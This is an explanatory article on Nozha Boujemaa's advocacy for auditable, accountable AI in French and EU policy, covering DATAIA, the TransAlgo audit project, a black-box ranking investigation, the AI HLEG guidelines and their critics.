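# Nozha Boujemaa's advocacy for trustworthy AI in European policy

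## Who Nozha Boujemaa is and what she argues

Nozha Boujemaa is a French computer scientist who argues that companies and public bodies must build artificial intelligence so that outsiders can check it. She began in image search and directed a research centre of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. In 2018 she became a vice-chair of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a 52-member body that the European Commission set up that year. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines defined "trustworthy AI" in EU policy as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Boujemaa then moved into industry, first to Median Technologies, a medical imaging firm, and later to IKEA's largest retailer. The OECD biography *Nozha Boujemaa* lists her current post as Digital Trust Officer at the sports retailer Decathlon.

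### From medical imaging to policy

Boujemaa earned a master's degree in physical sciences in Tunis in 1987, then another in medical imaging at Université Paris-Sud, and did a medical imaging internship at General Electric. She completed a doctorate in computer science at Université Paris Descartes in 1993. These dates come from the CV on *Dr. Nozha Boujemaa*, her staff page at aivancity, a French school of AI where she is an expert professor. She joined Inria as a researcher in 1998 and headed IMEDIA, its image and multimedia search group, from 2000 to 2010.

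Boujemaa co-wrote a 2012 paper on an approximate indexing method for finding images by their content. Image search engines need such methods because pictures often have no captions. The classic approach describes each picture's colours, textures and shapes as a list of numbers, then finds the stored pictures whose numbers are closest to those of the query. A computer can compare a few thousand pictures one by one, but many millions would take too long, so researchers build indexes that make the search much faster and slightly less accurate.

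But the numbers don't show what a person would call the picture, so someone has to label examples, which is slow work. Semi-supervised learning needs fewer labels because the program trains on a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one, and the way the unlabelled examples cluster helps it place the boundary between categories. Boujemaa combined this with active learning, in which the program selects the examples whose labels would help it most and a person labels only those.

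Inria credits her with more than 150 publications and says the work has been used in web search, cyber-security, audiovisual archives and satellite imagery. She supervised the development of IKONA, a search engine that won the French benchmark ImagEval. She also co-led Pl@ntNet, a biodiversity project, and took part in a European project against child abuse with Europol and the French judicial police.

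Boujemaa moved into policy work gradually. From 2010 to 2015 she directed Inria's Saclay centre, south of Paris, and spent a year of that time on a national course about science, technology and society. In 2013 she became founding director of a Digital Society Institute at Université Paris-Saclay. From 2016 she advised Inria's chief executive on big data, particularly its social and economic effects. Between 2017 and 2019 she ran DATAIA, a new research institute, and TransAlgo, Inria's project on algorithmic transparency, while sitting on expert groups for the EU and the OECD.

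### The argument, step by step

Boujemaa has also written on AI for the newspaper *Le Monde* since 2018, according to her CV. She laid out the steps of her argument in a November 2017 article and in November 2018 slides titled *Towards Trustworthy AI*. The article appeared in *L'entreprise à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle*, a magazine issue from INHESJ, the French institute for advanced studies in security and justice.

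Boujemaa starts by treating data and algorithms as one thing to examine. She wrote that they come as a pair in any digital service, and she called the pair an "algorithmic system". An inspector who reads only the code of a hiring tool will miss what the tool learned from the employer's past hiring, and one who looks only at the hiring records will miss what the code does with them.

She argued that such systems have moved from describing the past to predicting and prescribing. In the slides she treats algorithms as prescribers because they rank, recommend and score, and people act on the results. This is an empirical claim, and its weak form is easy to support. Pavel and Serris (2016), in *Modalités de régulation des algorithmes de traitement des contenus*, a report to the French minister for digital affairs, described algorithms that order search results, recommend products and calculate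 the risk that a borrower will default. A stronger claim would require measuring how much each service influences people, since the effect surely differs between a film recommendation and a credit score.

Boujemaa's central premise is information asymmetry, meaning that the maker of a digital service knows more about how it works than its user does. She traced to this gap concerns about whether a system is neutral, fair, secure, free of discrimination and "loyal", a French term that means roughly dealing honestly with its users. She counted professional customers among the users who lack this knowledge. On this view, a hospital that buys diagnostic software is in much the same position as a shopper looking at recommended shoes.

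Nobody seriously disputes that the gap exists, but it is more complicated than the premise suggests, as an example from Pavel and Serris shows. In an older credit-scoring program, the bank computes a score from salary, age, occupation and length of employment and compares it with a threshold, so a clerk can explain a refusal fairly easily. A machine-learning model instead learns from the bank's experience with earlier borrowers. If the model is a neural network, training makes many small changes to the weights of its connections, and Pavel and Serris concluded that this makes any particular result very hard to explain. The bank, as the model's maker, knows far more than the applicant about the model's data and purpose, but it may know little more about why the model refused this one person. If so, forcing makers to disclose what they know would close only part of the gap, and somebody would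 have to run tests to find out the rest.

Boujemaa adds in the slides that design choices and training data reflect opinions. Someone decides what the system should predict, which records to train it on and which mistakes to tolerate. For example, a bank that trains a model on its past borrowers doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its earlier judgements about whom to trust affect the new model. The claim that such choices change the output is factual, and anyone with enough access can test it by altering a choice and comparing the results. Calling the output unfair also requires a value judgement about which differences between people are acceptable, which testing cannot provide.

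Boujemaa argues that a system needs robustness, so that it keeps working properly when conditions change or someone attacks it. It also needs traceability, which is a record of the data and tools behind each result, and auditability, which lets someone else examine its data, design and behaviour. She uses "responsible by design" to mean building in traceability, transparency and auditability from the start. The idea already appears in the INHESJ article, where she wrote of "accountability by construction" alongside the better-known principle of privacy by design.

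That phrase combines two claims. The first is a value judgement that users' interest in having a system checked outweighs the cost to the maker and the maker's wish for secrecy. The second is an engineering claim that starting early is better than starting late, and there are decent reasons to believe it. A company that kept no record of its training data will struggle to reconstruct one, and Boujemaa observed that privacy principles are easy to state but require changes to the infrastructure for storing and processing data. But her article gives no figures for what an early start costs or saves, and for a small firm with an experimental product, it could well cost more than it saves.

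Boujemaa wants accountability as well as auditability. Auditability is a property of the system, whereas accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to answer for what the system does. Without accountability, an auditor can find a fault in an auditable system and have nobody to take it to. Pavel and Serris proposed that companies name a "chief algorithm officer", the team or person responsible for an algorithm that users can see at work.

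Boujemaa also endorsed a softer approach by co-signing a report on research ethics in machine learning by CERNA, the ethics committee of Allistene, an alliance of French digital research bodies. The online collection *AI ethics-guideline research-ethics* has extracts from the 2018 English edition, in which the committee argued that scientists have "a share of collective responsibility" for the effects of their work, even when those effects are hard to predict. The committee set aside science-fiction scenarios. Its stated aim was to encourage researchers to reflect on their work, and it used "researcher" to include engineers, developers and entrepreneurs.

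The report has remained in use as teaching material. Fort (2023), in *Éthique et données*, a lecture on charters and good practice, listed it as a source alongside the draft guidelines of the AI HLEG. But it does little to reduce information asymmetry, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer has reflected carefully. Collective responsibility also makes it hard to hold a named person accountable when something goes wrong. CERNA therefore offers little support for the demand for audits.

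Boujemaa then argues that trust becomes a competitive advantage. This is a forecast about markets, and probably the weakest step in her argument. It is somewhat plausible when the customer is a business that must answer for its own decisions, since it has good reason to prefer a supplier who opens the system to inspection. In other markets, her own premises count against it. If customers cannot see how a system works, they cannot tell a careful supplier from one that merely advertises well, and the careful supplier bears the extra cost without earning a better price. In the 2017 article she also warned that a few technology giants hold most of the data, which could lead to unfair competition. People who distrust a dominant platform may then have no alternative. For trust to become a competitive advantage, customers need a third party whose verdict they believe.

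The law can provide one, and she argues that technical tools must work alongside legal rules. In the INHESJ article, she wanted researchers to work with regulators such as the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on technical procedures for checking whether a system complies with the law. Pavel and Serris had come to a similar view the year before. They asked for the capacity to test algorithms, through a scientific platform for testing methods and a specialised unit inside the consumer protection authority, and declined to propose a new set of rules.

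The practical side of her argument seems right. A ban on discrimination is hard to enforce if no one can test the system, and no one has to act on the test results unless the law requires it. People who accept the rest of her argument can still disagree on two political choices: how strict the law should be and who should pay for the checks.

### DATAIA

Boujemaa founded DATAIA in 2017 to try to get the research for this programme done, and directed it until 2019. The interdisciplinary data science institute was first called I2-DRIVE, and its full title included the words "Intelligence, Values and Ethics". It had been renamed DATAIA by its public launch on 15 February 2018, according to the University of Versailles (UVSQ) in *Événement de lancement de l'Institut DATAIA*.

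The French National Research Agency funded DATAIA under a state programme called Investments for the Future, according to CentraleSupélec's *Inauguration of the DATAIA convergence institute*. The programme supported ten "convergence institutes", on subjects from climate to migration, each meant to gather many disciplines around one problem. DATAIA brought together 130 academics from the universities and engineering schools around Saclay. Its members included three universities (Paris-Sud, Versailles and Évry), national research bodies such as the CNRS, the CEA and Inria, and schools such as École Polytechnique and the business school HEC.

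Boujemaa's article doubles as a prospectus for the institute. She set it four challenges:

- getting from data to knowledge and decisions, with models whose decisions people can explain
- understanding why deep learning works, and opening the "black box" to see what a network has learned
- digital trust, which covered fairness, non-discrimination and accountability by construction
- the economics and regulation of data, including the concentration of data in a few companies

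Each project had to draw on at least two of the institute's pillars and would pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working in pairs. Célia Zolynski, a lawyer from Versailles, and Nicolas Anciaux, a computer scientist at Inria, illustrated the intended mixture on launch day with a joint talk on what happens to privacy when individuals manage their own personal data.

Boujemaa also planned a club of industrial members, who would help write the research agenda and supply use cases for projects. This could help university researchers, who rarely see commercial systems from the inside. It also carried a risk for an institute whose programme included trust, because some of the firms helping to choose the research questions might be the ones whose systems needed checking.

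DATAIA reports 40 funded workshops, 14 data challenges (three of them international) and seven summer schools. The themes it lists for its own workshops are fermentation, anomaly detection, the life sciences, the mathematical foundations of AI, and the environment, none of which is about transparency or audits. These counts measure activity, and a better test of the trust programme would be whether a regulator or a company has adopted a method from one of its projects.

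The institute has since grown well beyond its founder's plan. It is now a full part of Université Paris-Saclay, and since 2021 it has concentrated on the university's overall AI strategy. According to Université Paris-Saclay (2025), it has more than 800 researchers in 47 laboratories, under Frédéric Pascal, an applied mathematician who became director in 2023. In May 2024 the government chose it as one of nine national "AI clusters". *The 'DATAIA-Cluster' project*, a notice from RITM, one of the participating laboratories, puts the funding at €20 million. The cluster aims to make France a world leader in AI, train many more students, connect research with teaching and innovation, and adapt quickly as the technology changes. Ethics is listed under the first aim, alongside ecology and sovereignty, whereas digital trust was one of the four challenges in Boujemaa's original programme.

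## Testing algorithms from outside: TransAlgo and the case for audits

TransAlgo aimed to build software that tests other software. It grew out of an October 2015 request from Axelle Lemaire, France's junior minister for digital affairs, who asked a state advisory council how the government could regulate the algorithms that filter, rank and recommend content online. Two engineers, Pavel and Serris, took on the job. Their report is dated 13 May 2016 and became public on 15 December.

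Earlier proposals had relied on users. In 2015 the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), which advised the government on digital matters, suggested creating an agency to rate the "loyalty" of algorithms, with an open network of contributors. According to the CNIL's *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?*, a December 2017 report on the ethics of algorithms, the agency would have gathered existing information and tools and let people report suspicious practices. The Digital Republic bill then provided for a citizen platform where users could compare their opinions of online services, but the Senate removed that provision. It would also have included published indicators of how well each service met its duties.

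Pavel and Serris made a scientific platform their first recommendation instead. This made sense because a shopper can report an odd search result but can't tell what other people got for the same query, whereas software can send the query thousands of times. The platform would start as a portal for testing tools and later grow into shared software with its own engineers. Academic researchers would lead it with public money, and companies could bring in their own components for voluntary tests. It would cover websites, phone apps and the software embedded in devices.

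Their second recommendation was the specialist unit inside the DGCCRF, the French consumer-protection authority. They suggested a staff of about six, following the model of a nine-person office that the US Federal Trade Commission had set up in 2015. Researchers would develop the tests, and civil servants would run them and bring cases.

Inria ran the platform with support from CNNum and the Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of engineering schools. Boujemaa, who led the project, presented it on 23 January 2017, when the data protection authority, the CNIL, opened a national debate on algorithms. *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (CNIL, 2017) contains the minutes.

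### What an outside test can check

An algorithm audit checks a system's behaviour against the law, its maker's promises or ethical rules. Pavel and Serris divided the technical work into three tasks: identify the input and output data, test the algorithm on a scale large enough to show what it really does, and state the quality of its results.

The first task is the easiest. Boujemaa's example was a torch app that won't install without access to the phone's contacts. A torch has no obvious use for contacts, so the request alone gives an investigator a reason to ask questions. Inria and the CNIL had already worked on this problem in a project called Mobilitics, using software that measured the information entering and leaving an app and the app's calls to the phone's operating system. Boujemaa said such measurements had made it possible to trace data back to the organisation responsible and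 confront it with its contradictions. But the method can't show what happens to the data after it reaches the company's servers.

Her example of an online shop that recommends a product illustrates the second task. The shop may recommend the product because it suits the customer or because the seller has too many in the warehouse. One recommendation can't show which, since a product may be both suitable and overstocked. A tester would have to send many queries from similar customers while stock levels changed and see whether the recommendations followed the stock. This is difficult because outsiders seldom know the stock levels.

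Discrimination between customers is easier to test, because the tester can create simulated customers. Researchers at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had built a tool, AdFisher, that compares what online trackers collect about a user with the advertisements the user then sees. Pavel and Serris also cited a White House report that said it is often straightforward to test whether an algorithm's prices correlate with race or gender.

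Even a clear audit result has to be judged against a standard, and testing cannot settle which standard is right. Boujemaa accepted that commercial ranking could be an innovative business model, provided that consumers know about it and have a choice. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had set a stricter standard in 2014. As the CNIL explained, the court's principle of loyalty also limits which criteria a platform may choose, because the platform must not use its ranking for purposes unrelated to users' interests. A shop that openly promotes its surplus stock might therefore pass an audit under Boujemaa's standard and fail one under the court's.

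The third task is to assess how good the results are. In *Algorithms to keep other algorithms in line!*, an article on the website of the telecoms company Orange, Boujemaa asked how a driver would know whether a satnav suggested a route because it was fastest or because it passed places of commercial interest. A tester can time the suggested route against the alternatives over many journeys, then report how often the satnav misses the fastest one and by how many minutes. This would tell drivers most of what they need, but it wouldn't show that shops had paid for the detours, since poor traffic data could also produce slow routes.

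French law required little of this. Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues pointed out in *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?* that anyone who publishes an opinion poll in France must give the sample size and margin of error, while the law had no similar rule for automated decisions. They also wanted users to know the risk of error, and noted that a 30% error rate matters much more in predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend than in guessing what a Netflix user will like.

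### The ranking that investigators could not reproduce

An investigation by the DGCCRF shows how difficult the second task can be. The company, which Pavel and Serris anonymized as X, ran a website that ranked tourist establishments with a proprietary algorithm, using users' contributions. People in the trade complained that the ranking was opaque and did not match what they knew of the business.

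The investigators took a sample of establishments and collected all the public data that went into the ranking. They then ranked the sample by the criteria X announced on its site and compared the result with the order X displayed. Because some of the criteria were vague, they tried different definitions and weights, but none of the resulting rankings matched X's.

This was a black-box audit, which uses only inputs and outputs, without access to the source code. It showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. X might have used an unannounced criterion or a weight the investigators had not tried, or someone might have altered the order by hand. X barely answered the investigators' requests for information. The DGCCRF nevertheless combined the test with its other evidence and took action against X for a misleading commercial practice.

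X then contested the method, replying that the algorithm considered a new criterion, the age of the reviews, and calculated to 16 decimal places, which made ties between establishments almost impossible. The point about decimals has some merit. If two hotels' scores differ only in a late decimal place, a tiny error in one weight can swap them, so a nearly correct reconstruction can still produce a different order. A sensible test would therefore measure how much the two rankings differ and how large a difference such errors could explain, instead of looking for an exact match.

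At the CNIL event, Boujemaa said that transparency means studying how an algorithm behaves and checking that it complies with the law and with ethical rules. She added that this does not require knowing the source code. The case partly supports her. The complaint was that X misled people about its ranking, and to prove this the DGCCRF only needed to show that the announced criteria did not produce the displayed order. X's defence may even have helped the DGCCRF, because if the site had never mentioned the age of reviews, X was close to admitting that its public description was incomplete.

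But the word "new" left X room to dispute the findings, because a company can add a criterion after a test and say that the investigators examined a version no longer in use. A dated record of each version would settle that dispute, but inputs and outputs alone will not. The investigators could also offer only a finite number of combinations as proof, so X could always say that they had missed the right one. Pavel and Serris concluded that enforcers need to know an algorithm's criteria and their weights, and that an improvised statistical method is too easy to contest.

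Reading the code would not have been a complete answer either, because learned models are so opaque. Dominique Cardon, a sociologist who spoke at the CNIL event, wanted the data that go into the system and the objective it learns to pursue to be made public. Paul Duan, another speaker, gave the example of YouTube, saying its recommendations favoured the video that would hold the visitor longest. An outsider might eventually infer such an objective from thousands of recommendations, but making the company disclose it is much quicker.

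So Boujemaa was right about source code, but her claim is too strong if it means that auditors need no help from inside. They often need criteria, version records, training data or a statement of the objective. The traceability she demanded would supply much of this, so her claim about source code seems to be as much about trade secrets as about method. Companies are more likely to accept an audit that doesn't examine their code.

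### Proof and responsibility

Cardon welcomed TransAlgo because he thought it would change the standard of proof. Until then, he said, people who criticised an algorithm had relied on screenshots taken in front of a bailiff, which did not worry the companies or their lawyers. Other people can repeat a systematic test, and it can show a pattern rather than one result that one person saw at one moment.

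The DGCCRF had already gone well beyond screenshots, but X still found grounds to contest its work. Better software would have helped with the tolerance for small errors, but a court also has to accept the method. Pavel and Serris asked what such checks would be worth as evidence but did not settle the question. They also warned that existing methods were too slow and costly to keep up with the technology. They quoted Julie Brill, a US trade commissioner, who said her agency had needed nearly four years to study the use of credit scores in car insurance alone.

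Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian philosopher of law, had made a different objection earlier that afternoon. She said that letting people audit algorithms would be good but not enough, and that transparency was especially inadequate if it released anyone from responsibility. She also doubted that transparent processing means much when the data are opaque, since anonymisation removes the traces of how people produced them.

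Rouvroy's worry about responsibility is practical. A bank could pass an audit for discrimination and then answer every rejected applicant by pointing to the certificate. The audit would have tested averages over many applicants, but the bank would still owe each person it rejected a reason. Boujemaa wanted accountability as well as auditability, so Rouvroy's objection is weaker against her full position than against a policy that adopts audits without accountability. Such a policy is tempting because a government can buy an audit more easily than it can decide who should answer for the result.

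### What became of TransAlgo

There is little record of what TransAlgo produced. Gobelins (2017), a dossier from a Paris design school for a CNNum project, described it as a first concrete means of testing platforms' algorithms and said it was being set up. Boujemaa told Orange that the "ultimate objective" was to develop algorithms that could audit the behaviour of other algorithms.

Besse and colleagues, writing after Cédric Villani's 2018 government-commissioned report on AI, still described TransAlgo as something Inria had "proposed". Five working groups were to produce tools for it. They covered search and recommendation; bias and explanation in machine learning; data protection; measurement of communication networks; and online influence, including disinformation and impersonation. The catalogue entry for the 2017 conference paper *Transalgo and DataIA* has no summary.

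This evidence includes no finished tool, no audit of a named service and no clear end date for the project. TransAlgo may have trained people or shaped later work without leaving much trace, but the evidence doesn't show that it changed how any particular platform behaved.

By late 2019 the government had told a senator who asked about an authority to regulate algorithms that it did not intend to create one. Its reply, published in the Sénat's *Régulation des algorithmes* (2019), says that it wanted existing regulators to build up their technical skills instead, and it promised a shared service of data scientists to help them. The government also insisted that a platform's duty to inform consumers could not override the company's right to keep its technology secret. The reply does not mention TransAlgo.

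### Who does the work now

The Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), a state unit that began in 2020, fits this promise. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2023*, PEReN employs data scientists and developers with skills in algorithm audits and serves both ministries and independent regulators. It is closer to Pavel and Serris's second recommendation than to their first, though it helps many authorities and is not part of the DGCCRF.

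PEReN is far more solid than TransAlgo appears to have been. It counted 70 projects in 2023 and had an agreement with the European Commission to support the enforcement of EU platform law. Besides audits, it built a browser extension that warns people about scam websites, advised on age checks for pornography sites and began testing generative AI. It had no budget line of its own in 2023 and depended on a directorate of the economy ministry for staff and running costs. Some of its work is too confidential to include in its annual report, which is understandable during an investigation but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the audits work.

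A state unit doesn't solve the methodological problem. *The Algorithm Black Box* (Lenoir and Polyakova, 2021) noted the creation of PEReN but listed developing a properly tested audit framework, usable across many technologies, among the remaining challenges.

Inria took up that problem in a project called Regalia. Benoit Rottembourg, who described it in *ERCIM News* in 2022, set four conditions for a black-box audit:

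- The queries must be statistically representative and reveal the algorithm's real activity.
- The platform must not be able to spot them as fake, or it could change its answers.
- They must cover enough kinds of behaviour to catch any significant harm.
- There must be few enough of them to spare the platform disruption and the auditor long computing times.

These conditions conflict. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a system refuses one group of applicants, and the true rate is near half. About 400 independent queries will usually give the answer to within five percentage points. Narrowing that to one point takes nearly 10,000, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. The auditor then has to repeat this for every other group and type of application, and a platform would notice so many similar queries.

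Rottembourg named the multi-armed bandit problem as a useful framework for limiting the number of queries. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of coins between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. An auditor can likewise try a few queries in many places and then concentrate on those where the first answers look suspicious. Rottembourg noted that advertising systems use the same mathematics to choose what to show people.

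The X investigation did quite well on two of the four conditions. It used public data, so it placed little burden on the site and gave it few fake queries to detect. It fell short on conclusiveness, the condition that matters in court.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 addresses this weakness by giving auditors access to companies' data and premises. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors all relevant data and answer their questions, so X could not have ignored such requests without breaking the law. The companies must also publish the audit report and, if the auditors make recommendations, a further report on what they did in response. These rules are much stronger than voluntary testing on an academic platform, and they rely less on outsiders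 being able to learn enough from an algorithm's behaviour alone.

Judging the quality of these audits is harder. Cnam's *Inter-transparence* (2025), presented at a Paris event on the Act that October, describes the law's many transparency measures as isolated from one another. Platforms publish transparency reports, risk assessments, audit reports and follow-up reports, while regulators and other bodies publish their own. *Inter-transparence* found that a full comparison of the data was not yet possible. If readers can't compare two platforms' figures, they will also struggle to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

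Platforms pay for their own audits. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and excludes firms that sold the platform related services in the previous year. Those rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. This incentive does not show that any particular audit was poor. A regulator could test fairly for leniency by having a publicly funded second team repeat a random sample of the audits and publish the differences.

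## Writing requirements for trustworthy AI: the EU expert group and the OECD

In June 2018 Boujemaa joined the AI HLEG, the group that would write an EU standard for auditors to judge AI systems against. Bdaily's *Université Paris-Saclay to advise EU on AI strategy* (2018) announced the nomination of Boujemaa, then director of DATAIA. The European Commission wanted the group to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment for EU institutions and governments. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, gave a detailed account of its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She explained that the guidelines could only be voluntary because expert groups cannot make binding rules.

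The members came from 28 countries and from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer groups. The Commission wanted this mix because earlier ethics statements had mostly given only principles, and this group had to tell developers what to do to make a system "transparent". The group first met on 27 June 2018, issued a draft on 18 December, received more than 500 comments over the next six weeks, and published the final text on 8 April 2019 after nine meetings. Some members criticised the tight deadline.

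### Who led the work

Boujemaa's OECD biography says she "led the development" of the guidelines, but official records show that the leadership was shared. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish executive, chaired the whole group. The *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* created two working groups, one for each document. DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, appointed a chair for each working group, who became a vice-chair of the full group and reported to Ala-Pietilä. The two vice-chairs were Boujemaa and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, whose slides, *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*, list him in the post from 2018 to 2020.

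"Led" is fair if Boujemaa chaired the ethics working group, as her biography implies, but neither the rules nor the minutes name the chair of each working group. "Co-chaired" would be less accurate, since the full group and each working group had one chair.

Other people did much of the drafting. European Commission slides for an October 2018 meeting in Helsinki show sub-groups under rapporteurs, with the vice-chairs coordinating them. The sub-groups had to send their sections to "Nathalie", who would circulate a master version. The group's deliberations were confidential, so outsiders can't tell which sentences, if any, Boujemaa wrote.

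### Three components, four principles, seven requirements

The December draft listed two components of trustworthy AI, with law and ethics combined in one. Several commenters objected that this confused legal duties with voluntary ones, and a small "legal task force" separated them, making three components (lawful, ethical and robust). Without this separation, a company might present good ethical conduct as a substitute for obeying the law.

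The group then took four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements, which Smuha set out with their parts:

| Requirement | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight |
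| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy |
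| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, redress |

Robustness, traceability, auditability and accountability were also the main demands in Boujemaa's slides of November 2018. But she presented the slides a month before the group published its draft, so she could have influenced the group or been influenced by it, and other members held similar views.

The requirements can conflict. A company that wants to check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority may need to know who belongs to that minority, but privacy rules discourage it from collecting that data. After commenters asked for help with such cases, the group added a section on trade-offs. The guidelines state that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form".

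### Auditability, from principle to checklist

The guidelines connect accountability mainly to the principle of fairness, since a person can contest a decision only if someone identifiable is accountable for it. Explicability also matters, but when nobody can explain why a model produced a result, the guidelines suggest traceability and auditability as alternative safeguards.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) makes auditability a key part of the accountability requirement, especially in critical applications. The full text adds that a company need not always publish its business model or intellectual property, and that independent auditors should be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights.

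The next level down is a list of questions, which organisations piloted between June and December 2019. The group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. Two of its questions are about auditability. The first is whether the organisation has set up mechanisms that make an audit easier, such as tracing the development process, recording where training data came from and logging what the system does. The second is whether independent third parties can audit the system. In the pilot, the second question applied only to systems affecting fundamental rights.

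Suppose a bank works through the list for a credit-scoring model. To answer "yes" to the first question honestly, it needs records of its training data and the model's decisions. To answer "yes" to the second, it must be able to give an outside auditor enough access to audit the model. It doesn't have to hire an auditor or publish its answers. It could even leave out both questions because, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, organisations can pick the relevant elements of ALTAI and add their own.

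If the bank answers "no", the only consequence is that the online tool can give it recommendations. O'Sullivan's team built this tool, according to AI4Europe's *ALTAI Assessment Tool*. The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* warns that the results are based on the organisation's own assessment and the expert group does not guarantee that a system meets the requirements.

ALTAI is probably useful to a conscientious team that hasn't thought about logs. It does very little to reduce the information asymmetry between the bank and its customers, who may never see the answers. A stronger option, a "European AI certification chain", had been proposed early on. Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, thought it was worth exploring in her September 2018 post, *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*.

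The group wanted to go further than a checklist. Its second document, published in June 2019, made 33 recommendations. Smuha noted that the document urged policymakers to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

### Metzinger and the missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, helped write the guidelines and was their best-known critic. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) for 8 November lists a "Red Lines" subgroup under "Thomas & Urs".

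Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the pair proposed red lines against research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial recognition and covert AI systems, among other things. According to Metzinger, industry members then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. Metzinger (2019) told an event at the European Parliament on 19 March that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". The final text instead discusses covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as "critical concerns".

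Metzinger called this "ethics washing", in which companies prolong a debate about ethics to delay or prevent laws. Häggström (2019) agreed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that did not make it into the final version.

Among the 52 members, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, including those from lobbying associations, and only four ethics experts. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, thought industry had too much weight. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

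Smuha replied that the group adopted the text by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Consensus is a better defence of the group's additions than of its deletions. The rules required a simple majority of members, or 27 people, to win a vote, so industry could not have won one alone. But when everyone is trying to reach consensus before a deadline, a determined minority can get a sentence removed by refusing to accept it, which favours members who want the document to contain less.

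People outside industry also pushed for some of the deletions. The draft had discussed the long-term risk that AI systems might become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if those concerns stayed in. Smuha confirmed that members argued about such risks until the last hour of the last meeting, and said that divisions on the most controversial points often did not follow stakeholder groups.

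Smuha also answered that the critics had blamed the wrong people, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and that plenty of binding EU law already applied to AI. All the members, including Metzinger, signed, and none used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. But in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best text in the world on the subject. Dignum and two other members, who founded ALLAI, said in its press release *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day* that they were proud to have contributed. Boujemaa does not seem to have replied to Metzinger in public.

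He also objected that "trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. The group could answer that its guidelines apply the term to the people and organisations around a system as well as to the system itself. Boujemaa's demand for accountability fits that reading well, but buyers seem unlikely to remember the distinction when a product carries the label.

The charge of ethics washing was partly a prediction, which can be roughly checked against later events. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, which suggests some delay. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation, and two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed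 to listen to its own experts. That July, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) concluded from the group's workshops that European citizens were already well protected in most cases. But the Commission proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation. Metzinger himself told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German academic magazine, that Europe's basic idea was exactly right.

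### The OECD and the World Economic Forum

Boujemaa worked on international principles in the same period. An OECD list of participants includes her in AIGO, the expert group that did preparatory work for the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's 36 member countries and six others adopted the principles in May 2019. Her biography says she "coordinated the work" on trustworthy AI principles at the OECD, but the list shows only that she took part, alongside people from companies, trade unions and universities. Wonki Min, a South Korean official, chaired the group.

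The two sets of principles are very similar, probably because some of the same people wrote both. Several AI HLEG members sat on the OECD group, as did the Commission. Smuha took the spread of the EU group's concepts as confirmation that its framework was sound, but agreement between groups that share members is weak evidence that either is right. The agreement did help the ideas spread, and in June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

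The OECD text is also more abstract. It holds those who develop and operate AI accountable for its proper functioning but, as Smuha observed, does not explain what adherence requires in practice. The EU guidelines, by contrast, require systems above a certain level of risk to be auditable.

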